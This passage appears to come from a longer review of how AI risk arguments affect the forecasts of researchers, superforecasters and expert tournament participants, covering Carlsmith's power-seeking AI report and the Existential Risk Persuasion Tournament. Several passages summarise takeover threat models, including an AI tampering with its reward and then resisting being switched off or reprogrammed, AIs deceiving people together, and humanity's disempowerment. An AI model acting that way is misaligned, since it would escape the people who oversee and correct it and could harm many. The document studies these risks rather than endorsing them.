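In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates found that the best predictor of a lasting effect was whether a researcher had said during the interview that they had changed their mind. Neither the researcher's expected date for AGI nor their sympathy for the arguments predicted a lasting effect. In notes accompanying *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates suggests that older, established people have more developed views of the world and need more dialogue before they change them.

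### What researchers were willing to read

An interviewer can explain the risk arguments to someone who would never have looked them up, but most researchers who become familiar with the arguments have to read about them, and they are more likely to finish texts they like. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine learning researchers to rate several introductions to AI safety on how much they liked them, agreed with them and found them informative.

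The researchers most liked a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher. A talk by Gates about the interviews and an article by the AI researcher Sam Bowman ranked next, followed by pieces by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Stuart Russell. The researchers tended not to like Cotra's essay, and they liked Carlsmith's even less. In their comments, they asked for empirical evidence and for authors who worked in AI, and they disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

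Readers of the results noticed that the favourite text, by Steinhardt, contains little about AI risk. Only part of his last post explains it, and one commenter pointed out that he makes no explicit claim about existential risk. People may have agreed with him because he said little that they doubted. Several commenters thought Gates and Burns should have asked how much each text changed the reader's mind. The suggestion is sensible because Americans found an argument about music production quite compelling.

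The authors' reputations may also have influenced the ratings. Machine learning researchers might call a claim insightful if it comes from Steinhardt but speculative if it comes from an outsider. One commenter proposed testing this by swapping the authors' names. Gates agreed that status probably mattered, but noted that the talk had done well even though its speaker was not an AI researcher.

If these preferences are typical, they would strengthen the selection effect that Trammell describes. Doubtful researchers would need a full, step-by-step argument like Carlsmith's to find the step they reject, but they seem especially likely to stop reading such a text early.

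### Whether exposure changes dates

The Harvard survey had no question about timing. Before and after reading a text, respondents in Field's experiment rated the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about. None of the texts had a significant effect on the ratings, and the statement combines when AGI will arrive with whether it deserves concern now, so it doesn't measure timelines alone.

Gates's interviews come closer, because Gates gave an argument when asking about dates. Gates described ten years of progress in deep learning, listed what the language model GPT-3 could do, and asked whether more investment, better algorithms and better hardware would eventually produce systems able to do every human job. Thirty researchers said at some point that this would never happen, but nine of them also gave a date. Four of the nine said more than 200 years, three said 50 to 200 and two said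 less than 50. Shermohammed and Gates checked four of these conversations and found that the date came after the "never", which suggests that those researchers had changed their minds. Even so, most of the nine went only from "never" to "a long time from now". Gates and Shermohammed also had the impression that people who had not thought about AGI timelines before were more likely to revise their estimates.

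Views on timing also seemed to affect how people received the risk arguments. Many researchers who expected AGI still rejected the arguments, but those who accepted them nearly always thought AGI would arrive eventually. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible has little reason to care what goals it would have. A text that explains alignment but gives no reason to expect AGI may not persuade such a reader, and an experimenter could mistake this for disagreement about alignment.

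*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports a much larger randomized test by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024 they assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to read one of three short texts, in which experts predicted that transformative AI would replace workers in many professions. The predicted date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the text. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's.

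Some participants read an expert forecast of 2026 and others read one of 2060. According to UC Merced's account of the experiment, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the forecasts made no meaningful difference to when participants expected jobs to disappear. Reading any of the three texts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment, but earlier dates did not generally raise concern more than later ones. Only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because readers found it more believable. With about 610 people per group, Menon and Zhang could have detected a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation, so their null result is much more informative than Field's.

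Participants in these experiments read a forecast but few of the reasons for it. Someone who doubts the experts' judgement, or suspects them of hype, can dismiss the forecast without learning anything about how fast AI is improving. None of the experiments gave people the evidence for an early date, such as the growth in training computation or in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and then asked whether they expected AGI sooner.

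## Forecasting teams that studied the same risk report

The participants in those studies spent at most about an hour on the arguments. Two teams of skilled forecasters spent much longer on Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI before publishing their own estimates. One team thought catastrophe about six times as likely as the other did, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. Their estimates should have been close together if unfamiliarity were the main reason forecasters disagree about AI risk.

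### A chain of six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, hacking and persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and that understand what they could do with power over people. He calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). He estimates the probability of each of his six premises assuming all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the risk.

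| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
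| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave no new numbers for the premises when he raised his total to more than 10% in May 2022.

The first premise is a timeline, but Carlsmith spends little of the report on it. He mentions Cotra's model, which gave a more than 65% chance of transformative AI by 2070, and Metaculus, where the median date for AGI was 2038 in April 2021. He invites readers who disagree to substitute their own number. Someone who studies the report therefore learns a lot about why AI might be dangerous but little about when it will arrive.

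Long chains of premises can mislead because people hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so each extra step tends to lower the total probability. People may also fail to fully assume that the earlier steps have happened when estimating a later one. Carlsmith compressed his argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but he admits that he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six. The chain also omits some routes to catastrophe, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. His low and high estimates for each premise gave totals from about 1% to 40%.

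### Samotsvety's forecasts

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started the forecasting group Samotsvety and invited people with strong records of accuracy, mostly on Good Judgment Open. The members discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over a few weekly meetings. Most had read it, though some who were short of time had only skimmed it or watched his presentation. About five had some expertise in AI. In Samotsvety (2022), Lifland recalls that he expected a lot of skepticism, but that almost everyone seemed to give at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave at least 10%.

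Eleven members then answered five questions in September 2022. Three of the questions came from the FTX Foundation, a philanthropic funder, which defined AGI as AI that would transform the world as profoundly as cheap AI that could replace all human labour. Lifland also calculated separate results for the five members who had not been highly engaged effective altruists before joining.

| Forecast | All 11 | The five | Range |
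|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100* | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| Transformative AI by 2100* | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

*Assuming no other catastrophe prevents such AI from being built.

Lifland combined the answers with a trimmed geometric mean of odds. He dropped the highest and lowest forecasts, converted the rest to odds, took their geometric mean and converted it back to a probability. Suppose five people answer 3%, 5%, 20%, 60% and 91%. Without the first and last, the odds are 1/19, 1/4 and 3/2. Their geometric mean is about 0.27, which is a probability of 21%. The ordinary average of those three forecasts is 28%. Because this method is equivalent to averaging log odds, one person who answered 99.99% could raise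 the result a lot without trimming.

The table understates how much the five differed from the others, because the first column includes them. If we ignore the trimming, the other six's forecasts work out to roughly 38% for a takeover by 2100, 38% for AGI within 20 years, and 76% for transformative AI by 2100. Their odds of a takeover were nearly four times those of the five, while their odds of AGI within 20 years were less than twice as high. They thought transformative AI by 2100 was slightly less likely than the five did. Community background was therefore associated with forecasts of risk far more than with forecasts of timing.

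Most of the eleven had studied the same report, so unfamiliarity with Carlsmith's arguments probably doesn't explain the difference in their risk estimates. The six may have read much more on the subject before joining, or they may have become effective altruists partly because they already found such worries plausible. The numbers for the five are also fragile, since each is based on only three forecasts if Lifland trimmed their answers in the same way. Several of the five had become more involved in effective altruism since joining, so they too had some exposure to the community.

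All the published forecasts date from after the discussions, so they cannot show whether the report made anyone more worried.

### Later dates from the same group

Eight members of Samotsvety forecast timelines again in January 2023. This time, Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI as AI that can pass for human when judges try hard to unmask it and it competes against a person who is in the top 5% for general knowledge and can consult experts. On average, the members gave this a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The dates by which they gave it a 50% chance averaged 2041. Four months earlier, the group had given AGI a 32% chance by late 2042, nearly the same chance it now gave for AGI by 2030.

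The change of definition may explain some of this. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023) pointed out that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had transformed the economy, or that an AI might pass the test but have little economic effect. Yagudin replied that the group had asked forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition.

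Samotsvety attributes the shift to more time thinking about the question, a greater focus on how AI might progress year by year, and experience with the latest systems. The members had also discussed how much to worry about selection effects in the arguments they had encountered. None of these reasons concerns alignment or instrumental convergence, and the group had studied Carlsmith's report before the first round.

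Lifland's median date for a form of general AI was about 2050 in July 2022, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 in January 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site. In the first months of 2026, he then moved a forecast date for automated coding earlier by more than a year, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He knew the risk arguments throughout, so learning them cannot explain these changes.

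The members agreed much more closely about when AGI would arrive than about how likely an AI takeover was. In January 2023, their forecasts for AGI by 2050 ranged from 44% to 75%. Earlier forecasts from a very similar group for an AI takeover by 2100 ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

### The superforecasters' review

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, recommended a $231,000 contract with the company Good Judgment for superforecasters to review his report. In September 2022, twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, each worked through the report alone and gave probabilities for its premises. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform where superforecasters could challenge one another, and others joined in. The final round was in May 2023.

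| Premise | Carlsmith | 10 AI experts, alone | 11 others, alone | All, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 65% | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 14% | 40% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 20% | 95% | 40% |
| Whole chain, estimated directly | 5% | 0.15% | About 0.3% | 1% |

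By May 2023, the superforecasters' median probabilities were higher than Carlsmith's for each of his first three premises. They considered APS systems more likely by 2070 than he did, and expected safe ones to be harder to build. But they disagreed with him about what would happen after developers released such systems. Multiplying their final medians gives a 10% chance of $1 trillion in damage, a 0.5% chance of disempowerment and a 0.2% chance of catastrophe.

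That 0.2% is only a fifth of their direct estimate of 1%, and the two figures moved in opposite directions. In September the product of all 21 reviewers' medians was about 0.9%, and the median direct estimate was 0.3%. Products of medians are therefore a poor guide to what the group believed. Some individuals' answers were also hard to reconcile. One AI expert gave the whole chain 5%, although their answers to the six premises multiply to 0.007%. Another gave 15%, although their answers multiply to 0.4%. They may have been thinking of routes to catastrophe that the premises don't cover, or lost track of what each premise assumed.

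The AI experts were more confident than the other superforecasters that APS systems would be developed, and they thought alignment would be harder, but they were no more worried overall. They thought high-impact failures were much less likely, and most doubted that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. With ten or eleven people in each group, chance could easily produce several of these differences. Carlsmith regards the premise about existential catastrophe as largely philosophical, since it depends on how good a future the AI systems in control would create, and forecasting skill helps little with that.

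### Where the teams part

The two teams answered three similar questions.

| Forecast | Samotsvety, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by about the start of 2043 | 32% | 12% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 60% |
| Existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 6% |

Samotsvety counted any existential catastrophe that AI causes, with no deadline, while the superforecasters counted only loss of control of AGI by 2200. But this difference in wording would have to have a very large effect to explain the gap between Samotsvety's 38% and the superforecasters' 6%. Samotsvety's five members from outside effective altruism gave 23%.

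The teams also disagreed about timing, especially over the next 20 years. The superforecasters put AGI by 2070 at 40%, half their figure for APS systems by the same date, presumably because they set a higher bar for AGI. Superforecasters in a separate 2022 tournament gave AGI by 2070 only 13%, on almost the same definition as Samotsvety's, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

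Differences in AGI timelines can explain only a small part of the gap in risk forecasts. Samotsvety did not publish a forecast for AGI by 2070, but it should be no higher than the group's 73% for AGI by 2100. Samotsvety therefore thought AGI by 2070 was at most 1.8 times as likely as the superforecasters did, but it thought catastrophe was more than six times as likely if AGI arrived by then.

Samotsvety did not publish forecasts for Carlsmith's individual premises either, but many of its members must have disagreed with the superforecasters about the fifth. The superforecasters gave disempowerment a 5% chance if the first four premises are true, so someone who accepted that figure would put disempowerment by 2070 at 5% at most, even if they were certain of the first four. Many Samotsvety members put it at 10% or more. A member who shared the superforecasters' views on the first four premises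 would have had to give the fifth about a 48% chance to reach 5% overall.

This premise is about whether people could regain control after AI systems had caused enormous damage. Twelve other people, two of them anonymous, reviewed Carlsmith's report separately, and their comments show why they disagreed about the premise. Aschenbrenner put the probability of disempowerment at 20%. He expected many competing powers, better cybersecurity, controls on computing hardware and help from other AI systems to make correction fairly easy, unless AI improved extremely fast or many systems deceived people together for a long time. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the probability at 95%. He thought much of the optimism depended on early warnings, and he saw many ways that useful warnings might never come. Soares thought only a narrow range of AI systems would be capable enough to do serious damage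 but weak enough for people to stop, and he doubted that governments would respond well even to a clear warning.

The twelve reviewers' estimates for the whole chain ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). Thorstad gave APS systems by 2070 a 75% chance, not far below Soares's 85%, but gave the alignment premise only 0.1%. Lifland and the AI researcher Neel Nanda both gave Carlsmith's own 65% for timelines, perhaps because they had seen his number, but their estimates for the whole chain were 30% and 9%. Each reviewer knew the argument well enough to criticise it in writing, so reading the report again would be unlikely to bring their estimates much closer together.

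Carlsmith suspects that forecasters mostly differ in how much weight they give to considerations that both sides know, which is harder to argue about than missing background. Some of the disagreement may still come from missing background, since Kokotajlo may know facts about AI development that Thorstad does not, and Thorstad may know objections that others have not considered. After reading the superforecasters' reviews, Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little, because their written arguments had not moved him much and he was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions. But he accepted that if higher numbers from them would have made him more worried, lower numbers should make him somewhat less worried.

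### Whether reading should earn a forecaster more weight

When Samotsvety published its 25% forecast for a takeover, a reader asked why Metaculus gave only 2% to 2.5%. The questions differed, because the Metaculus figure came from a series about disasters that kill a large share of humanity, and a takeover might not. Lifland replied that he gives Metaculus little weight on AI risk. He argued that its users have an incentive to make shallow forecasts on many questions and that anyone can join. He guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report.

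He ranked sources of AI risk forecasts by how much he would defer to them. People with great judgment who had spent a very long time on AI risk, such as Cotra and Carlsmith, came first. Samotsvety came second and groups of superforecasters third. AI experts with good judgment who had not thought much about forecasting the risk came fourth, though he was least sure about them. He gave surveys of AI researchers little weight, because their answers changed so much with the wording of the question.

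Epoch AI's staff reached a similar conclusion about timelines. They rated Samotsvety's forecast the best of those based on judgment rather than a formal model, and gave it a weight of 0.40, compared with 0.23 for Metaculus and 0.08 for the 2022 survey of AI researchers. However, choosing between Samotsvety's forecast and Metaculus's made little difference to the dates.

| Timeline forecast in Epoch AI's review | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 | Even odds by |
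|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 2039 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | 12% | 40% | 2059 |

Samotsvety's numbers here differ slightly from its own averages because Epoch AI combined the individual forecasts differently. If Lifland was right about how little Metaculus forecasters had read, people who had not studied the risk report gave almost the same dates as people who had. The two groups' risk forecasts, however, differed by a factor of about ten.

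Other readers defended Samotsvety on its accuracy. One pointed out that Lifland's record on Metaculus was about as good as that of the whole community combined, so a group of similar forecasters should do better still. Lifland added that he, Yagudin and Sempere had taken three of the top four places on another forecasting site, ahead of every superforecaster there, and he cited two poor superforecaster predictions, on the invasion of Ukraine and on Covid. A commenter objected that anyone can find a few bad predictions by a good group, and that a fair comparison would use questions chosen in advance. These records come mostly from questions that resolve within a year, so they are weak evidence of how accurately the forecasters can predict a takeover by 2100.

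Recruitment is a more serious problem. Samotsvety added some members through social connections, which Lifland says left it with more effective altruists than it would otherwise have had. He calculated the separate results for the five to reduce this bias, but 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the group is also selected for interest in AI. Lifland's ranking would increase the effect of that selection, because rewarding time spent on AI risk tends to favour people who were already worried about it.

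The superforecasters provide a better test of Lifland's argument about reading, because they had reviewed Carlsmith's report premise by premise. They estimated a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 6% chance of catastrophe if it arrives by then, or 2.4% overall. Lifland may be right that few Metaculus forecasters had read anything like the report, but the superforecasters arrived at nearly the same number as Metaculus.

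## A four-month forecasting tournament on existential risk

Samotsvety and the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report worked separately, so neither team had to answer the other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute instead had superforecasters and experts debate on shared teams in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It also offered prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. At the end, the AI experts still thought extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

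### Participants, stages and prizes

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, according to Bridget Williams's Institute post on the results. Rose Hadshar's Institute post on AI risk reverses the two numbers, but Williams must be right, because Hadshar's own results include forecasts from 88 superforecasters. The Institute's full report also counts 80 experts: 32 in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in climate and 15 who study long-run risks to humanity in general.

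The organisers looked for experts at universities, companies and organisations working on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. They chose the most qualified of several hundred applicants. They did not test how well anyone knew the arguments about AI. However, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters, so the experts as a group had probably read far more about the subject.

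*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with one of the organisers about the tournament's design. In the first stage, each participant made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. Participants then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

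Matt Clancy reports in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) that the tournament had 59 questions. Everyone had to forecast the main existential risks, but the organisers assigned each person only a random selection of 45 other questions, on subjects such as AI progress and the future of democracy. As a result, 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts answered the questions on AI risk, but only about 33 superforecasters and 9 AI experts forecast when advanced AI would arrive.

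The organisers could score forecasts about the next few years once the outcomes were known, but they could not wait until 2100 to award prizes. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, an earlier paper by the organisers, describes this method as challenging top forecasters to predict each other's judgments. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Suppose the median forecast for some disaster is 0.4% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. Ana thinks the true chance is 20%, but she predicts medians of 0.5% and 4%. Ben thinks it is 2% and predicts 2% for both groups. Ana gets the better score, even though her own forecast is much further from both medians.

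The idea is that if other forecasters are careful and honest, anyone predicting their forecasts has to consider the same evidence. The method also gave participants a reason to find out what the other side believed. But they could score well by learning the other side's numbers without understanding the reasons for them, and changing their own minds did not raise their reciprocal scores.

### Dates and risks

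Advanced AI, in the tournament's definition, is a single system that can do four things. It must pass for human during two hours of questioning by people trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. An AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The figures below come from Hadshar and from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

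| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI exists | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 45.5% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in one year, by 2100 | 2.75% | 25% | 19% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | – |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | – |

The 14-year gap between the dates is small compared with each group's uncertainty. The superforecasters' 90% range ran from 2035 to 2120 and the AI experts' from 2029 to 2100. Karger was struck by how much the groups agreed about what AI would be able to do. For example, experts expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters expected this by 2050. The groups disagreed much more about whether such abilities would transform the economy or kill people.

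Experts from other fields expected advanced AI at least as early as the AI experts did. About 15 of the 24 experts who gave a date worked outside AI, and their median must also have been close to 2046. In a survey after the tournament, 23 AI experts gave a median chance of 20% to AGI by 2070, while the median for all 59 experts who answered was 25%. Technical training in AI therefore probably doesn't explain why experts expected AI sooner than superforecasters did. An interest in existential risk, which experts in every field shared, is a more likely explanation, though it could have come before or after their views on timing.

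The same survey shows how much of the disagreement about risk came from timing. Superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%. Assuming it arrives by then, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, while the AI experts put it at 6%.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Chance of extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
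| The two multiplied | 0.13% | 1.2% | 9 |
| Tournament forecast of extinction from AI, same people | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |

Multiplying medians is a rough method, but here the products differ by the same factor as the direct forecasts. Differences over timing account for a factor of about 1.5, and differences over the danger of AGI account for a factor of 6. When the survey moved the deadline for extinction from 2100 to 2200, superforecasters tripled their estimate to 3%, while the AI experts raised theirs only to 7%. Some of the apparent disagreement about whether AGI would be deadly is therefore disagreement about how quickly the deaths would follow.

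The tournament forecasts show a similar pattern. The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030 (0.02% against 0.0001%), 37 times by 2050 and 8 times by 2100. The 2030 ratio deserves little weight because people find it hard to distinguish a chance of one in a million from one in a hundred thousand.

Some of the timing forecasts also appear inconsistent. The median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, but in the later survey gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey's definition of AGI, which was nearly the same as Samotsvety's in 2022, may be stricter than Bostrom's. Different definitions can't explain the inconsistency in the AI experts' forecasts of economic growth. They gave a 15% chance that growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070, but a 5% chance that it would do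 so in some year before 2100.

Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for some dangers, but not all. Both groups put the chance of extinction from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes by 2100 at about 0.004%. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups said they would give AI the largest share.

### What participants read and what they argued

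The organisers spent about six months defining the questions, and Karger mentions three pages on what counted as an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates from individuals and surveys. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. Participants therefore had access from the start to the conclusions of people who had studied the subject, including Carlsmith and the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over a century.

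Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. People who expected advanced AI soon pointed to impressive new language and image models, and to the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger models and more computing power will be enough to produce advanced AI. One team noted that researchers kept reaching milestones earlier than forecasters expected. Another cited forecasts from Cotra, Metaculus and the AI Impacts survey, all of which had recently moved to earlier dates.

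Others thought larger models would run into limits and that AGI would need at least one scientific breakthrough. They also expected training data to run short, spending to grow less quickly, and wars, recessions or regulation to slow research. Some compared AI to self-driving cars, where the first 90% of the problem took about 10% of the work. One team traced its disagreement to whether people extrapolated from the last one or two years or considered 75 years of overoptimistic predictions.

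Some forecasters gave late dates for reasons that had little to do with the pace of AI progress. A single system had to meet all four criteria, and several forecasters doubted that anyone would bother to test a powerful AI on *Montezuma's Revenge*. A forecaster who gave 2070 for this reason might have agreed with the experts about when AI would be that capable.

The most common argument for a low forecast of risk was that killing almost everyone would be extremely hard. Teams argued that even a hostile AI would have no reason to hunt down uncontacted tribes, people on small islands, or the two million people who live in the Sahara. One forecaster compared these groups to raccoons, which humans have never tried to exterminate. Others expected armies to resist, governments to regulate AI, and people to keep it away from nuclear weapons.

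Forecasters who gave high estimates explained why an AI might kill people and described several ways it might do so, from engineered pathogens to lowering the oxygen in the atmosphere so that metal would not corrode. One team's AI expert argued that an AI trained to earn a reward would often find it easier to tamper with the reward than to do the work. It would then have to stop people who noticed from switching it off or reprogramming it. The expert's teammates had at least come across this argument, which is known as instrumental convergence.

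A few of the replies suggest that the forecasters who wrote them had not fully understood the case for danger. One team's summary says it is unlikely that all AI systems would have "ill intent", but the argument requires only that an AI have a wrong goal. Another says that a human will always supervise, but does not address what happens if the AI can predict what its supervisor will notice. These forecasters may have lacked background that would have changed their forecasts.

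The argument about remote islands, by contrast, is a serious objection to forecasts of literal extinction, and people who know the AI risk literature well could accept it. But it can explain only a small part of the disagreement, because it does not apply to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The AI experts thought such a catastrophe was nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did.

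### How little the forecasts moved

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says this was true even of the most active participants. *The Extinction Tournament*, a review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that the Institute went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most still didn't want to change their answers.

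The forecasts did move within each group. The spread (standard deviation) of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38% during the tournament, and the spread of their forecasts about Bostrom fell by 42%. Among AI experts, the spreads rose by 35% and 207%, respectively. Only nine AI experts answered one question and five the other, so a single person could have caused either increase. The superforecasters' results are more reliable and suggest that they persuaded, or at least deferred to, one another.

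Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that too few people had answered the shorter-range questions both early and late in the tournament to measure whether their forecasts converged. We know that the two groups kept disagreeing about risk, but we know much less about whether debate brought their views on near-term AI progress closer together.

In reciprocal scoring, superforecasters predicted the experts' forecasts about as well as the experts did. This suggests that superforecasters knew what the experts believed and still did not move toward their forecasts. If so, Aumann's theorem would imply that the two groups had different priors or did not trust each other's reasoning. Superforecasters may have trusted their own record more, or doubted that several hundred hours of work on existential risk makes someone a better judge of it.

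The participants who scored best on these predictions also gave lower estimates of risk. The median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, compared with 3% among all AI experts, and 0.09% among the top fifth of superforecasters. If people who understand others well also forecast better, this is a reason to favour the lower numbers.

I would give this result little weight. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters got higher scores because they were better at predicting one another, and many had been discussing forecasts together for years. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so an expert who believed 0.3% and expected superforecasters to agree would have scored well, while an expert who believed 10% and made the same assumption would have scored badly, regardless of which expert was right about AI.

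### The organisers' explanation

Karger and colleagues consider the lack of movement puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayesians should. They argue that it is less puzzling if people mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when the results were less likely to embarrass them. Embarrassment is less likely for a forecast about 2100 than for one about next year, because the forecaster probably won't live to see the outcome.

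They offer two findings in support. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

The first finding has another possible explanation. The arguments about alignment and instrumental convergence concern systems far more capable than those of 2022 and do not imply that anything unusual will happen within two years. Even a consistent forecaster who was worried about AI would therefore have made ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones.

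The overestimates are harder to explain away, since they were mistakes that lowered people's scores. They may reflect who these participants spent time with, as 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. People who spend their time with others who find an argument convincing may come to expect everyone to agree. However, someone can misjudge how many people agree with them and still be right about AI.

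Both findings are about the worried participants, but superforecasters with low estimates were just as safe from being proved wrong about 2100 and had the same opportunity to look for confirmation. The lack of feedback could explain why both sides kept their estimates, but it gives no reason to think that either side's initial estimates were better.

If people seek confirmation more when feedback is further away, the two groups should have converged more on questions about the next few years than on questions about 2100. The organisers did not have enough early answers to test this. The agreement about asteroids and volcanoes fits their explanation, because geological records can constrain a forecast even when the outcome is far away. It fits equally well with the simpler view that people disagree where evidence is scarce. Some of the shorter-range questions have since resolved, and the Forecasting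 Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on them.

### What participants and critics thought went wrong

**The choice of experts.** A later survey gives no sign that the tournament's AI experts were unusually worried about human extinction, though people who volunteer for months of debate about it are probably more worried than their colleagues. A commenter on Hadshar's post thought the median would fall if the organisers could survey every AI expert. When Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers the following year, the median was 5%, compared with 3% in the tournament. The survey also counted severe disempowerment, which would raise the number.

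Selection may matter more in explaining why participants failed to agree. Applicants who already worked on existential risk had mostly formed their views long before June 2022. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Another reader of the results suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and that this openness, more than anything they had read, led them to accept arguments for catastrophe. The organisers could have checked this by giving all participants a personality test.

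**Anchoring.** The same commenter suspected that the experts had stayed close to the 5% that appeared four times in the background material. The public's very different answers in percentages and in odds suggest that people can be anchored in this way. But everyone in the tournament received the same material, and superforecasters ended below 0.5%. Pulling both groups towards 5% would have narrowed the gap between them, so anchoring can explain the gap only if it affected the experts much more.

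One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, believed the list had kept forecasts low because people treated Ord's 10% as the most extreme position a sensible person could take and did not want to go above it. Another recalled that about an eighth of his group had copied Carlsmith's chain of premises and put in their own numbers, which might have drawn them towards Carlsmith's 5%. The organisers could have found out whether the list raised or lowered forecasts by withholding it from some participants.

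Several participants complained about the quality of the debate. One called it barely better than ordinary internet discussion and said that only about a third of his group took part. One of his teammates had ruled out human extinction unless God decided to end the world. Another participant saw people give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which cannot be right, and saw a forecast that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. A participant with a better experience wrote that most of the best discussions came in the later stages, after some of the critics had stopped paying attention.

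The 169 participants wrote more than 5 million words across 59 questions, an average of only about 500 words per person per question. They wrote in comment threads rather than talking, and many were tired by the time superforecasters and experts met on the same teams. According to one participant, the organisers required people to post in the first team stage but not in the later ones, when the two sides were supposed to persuade each other.

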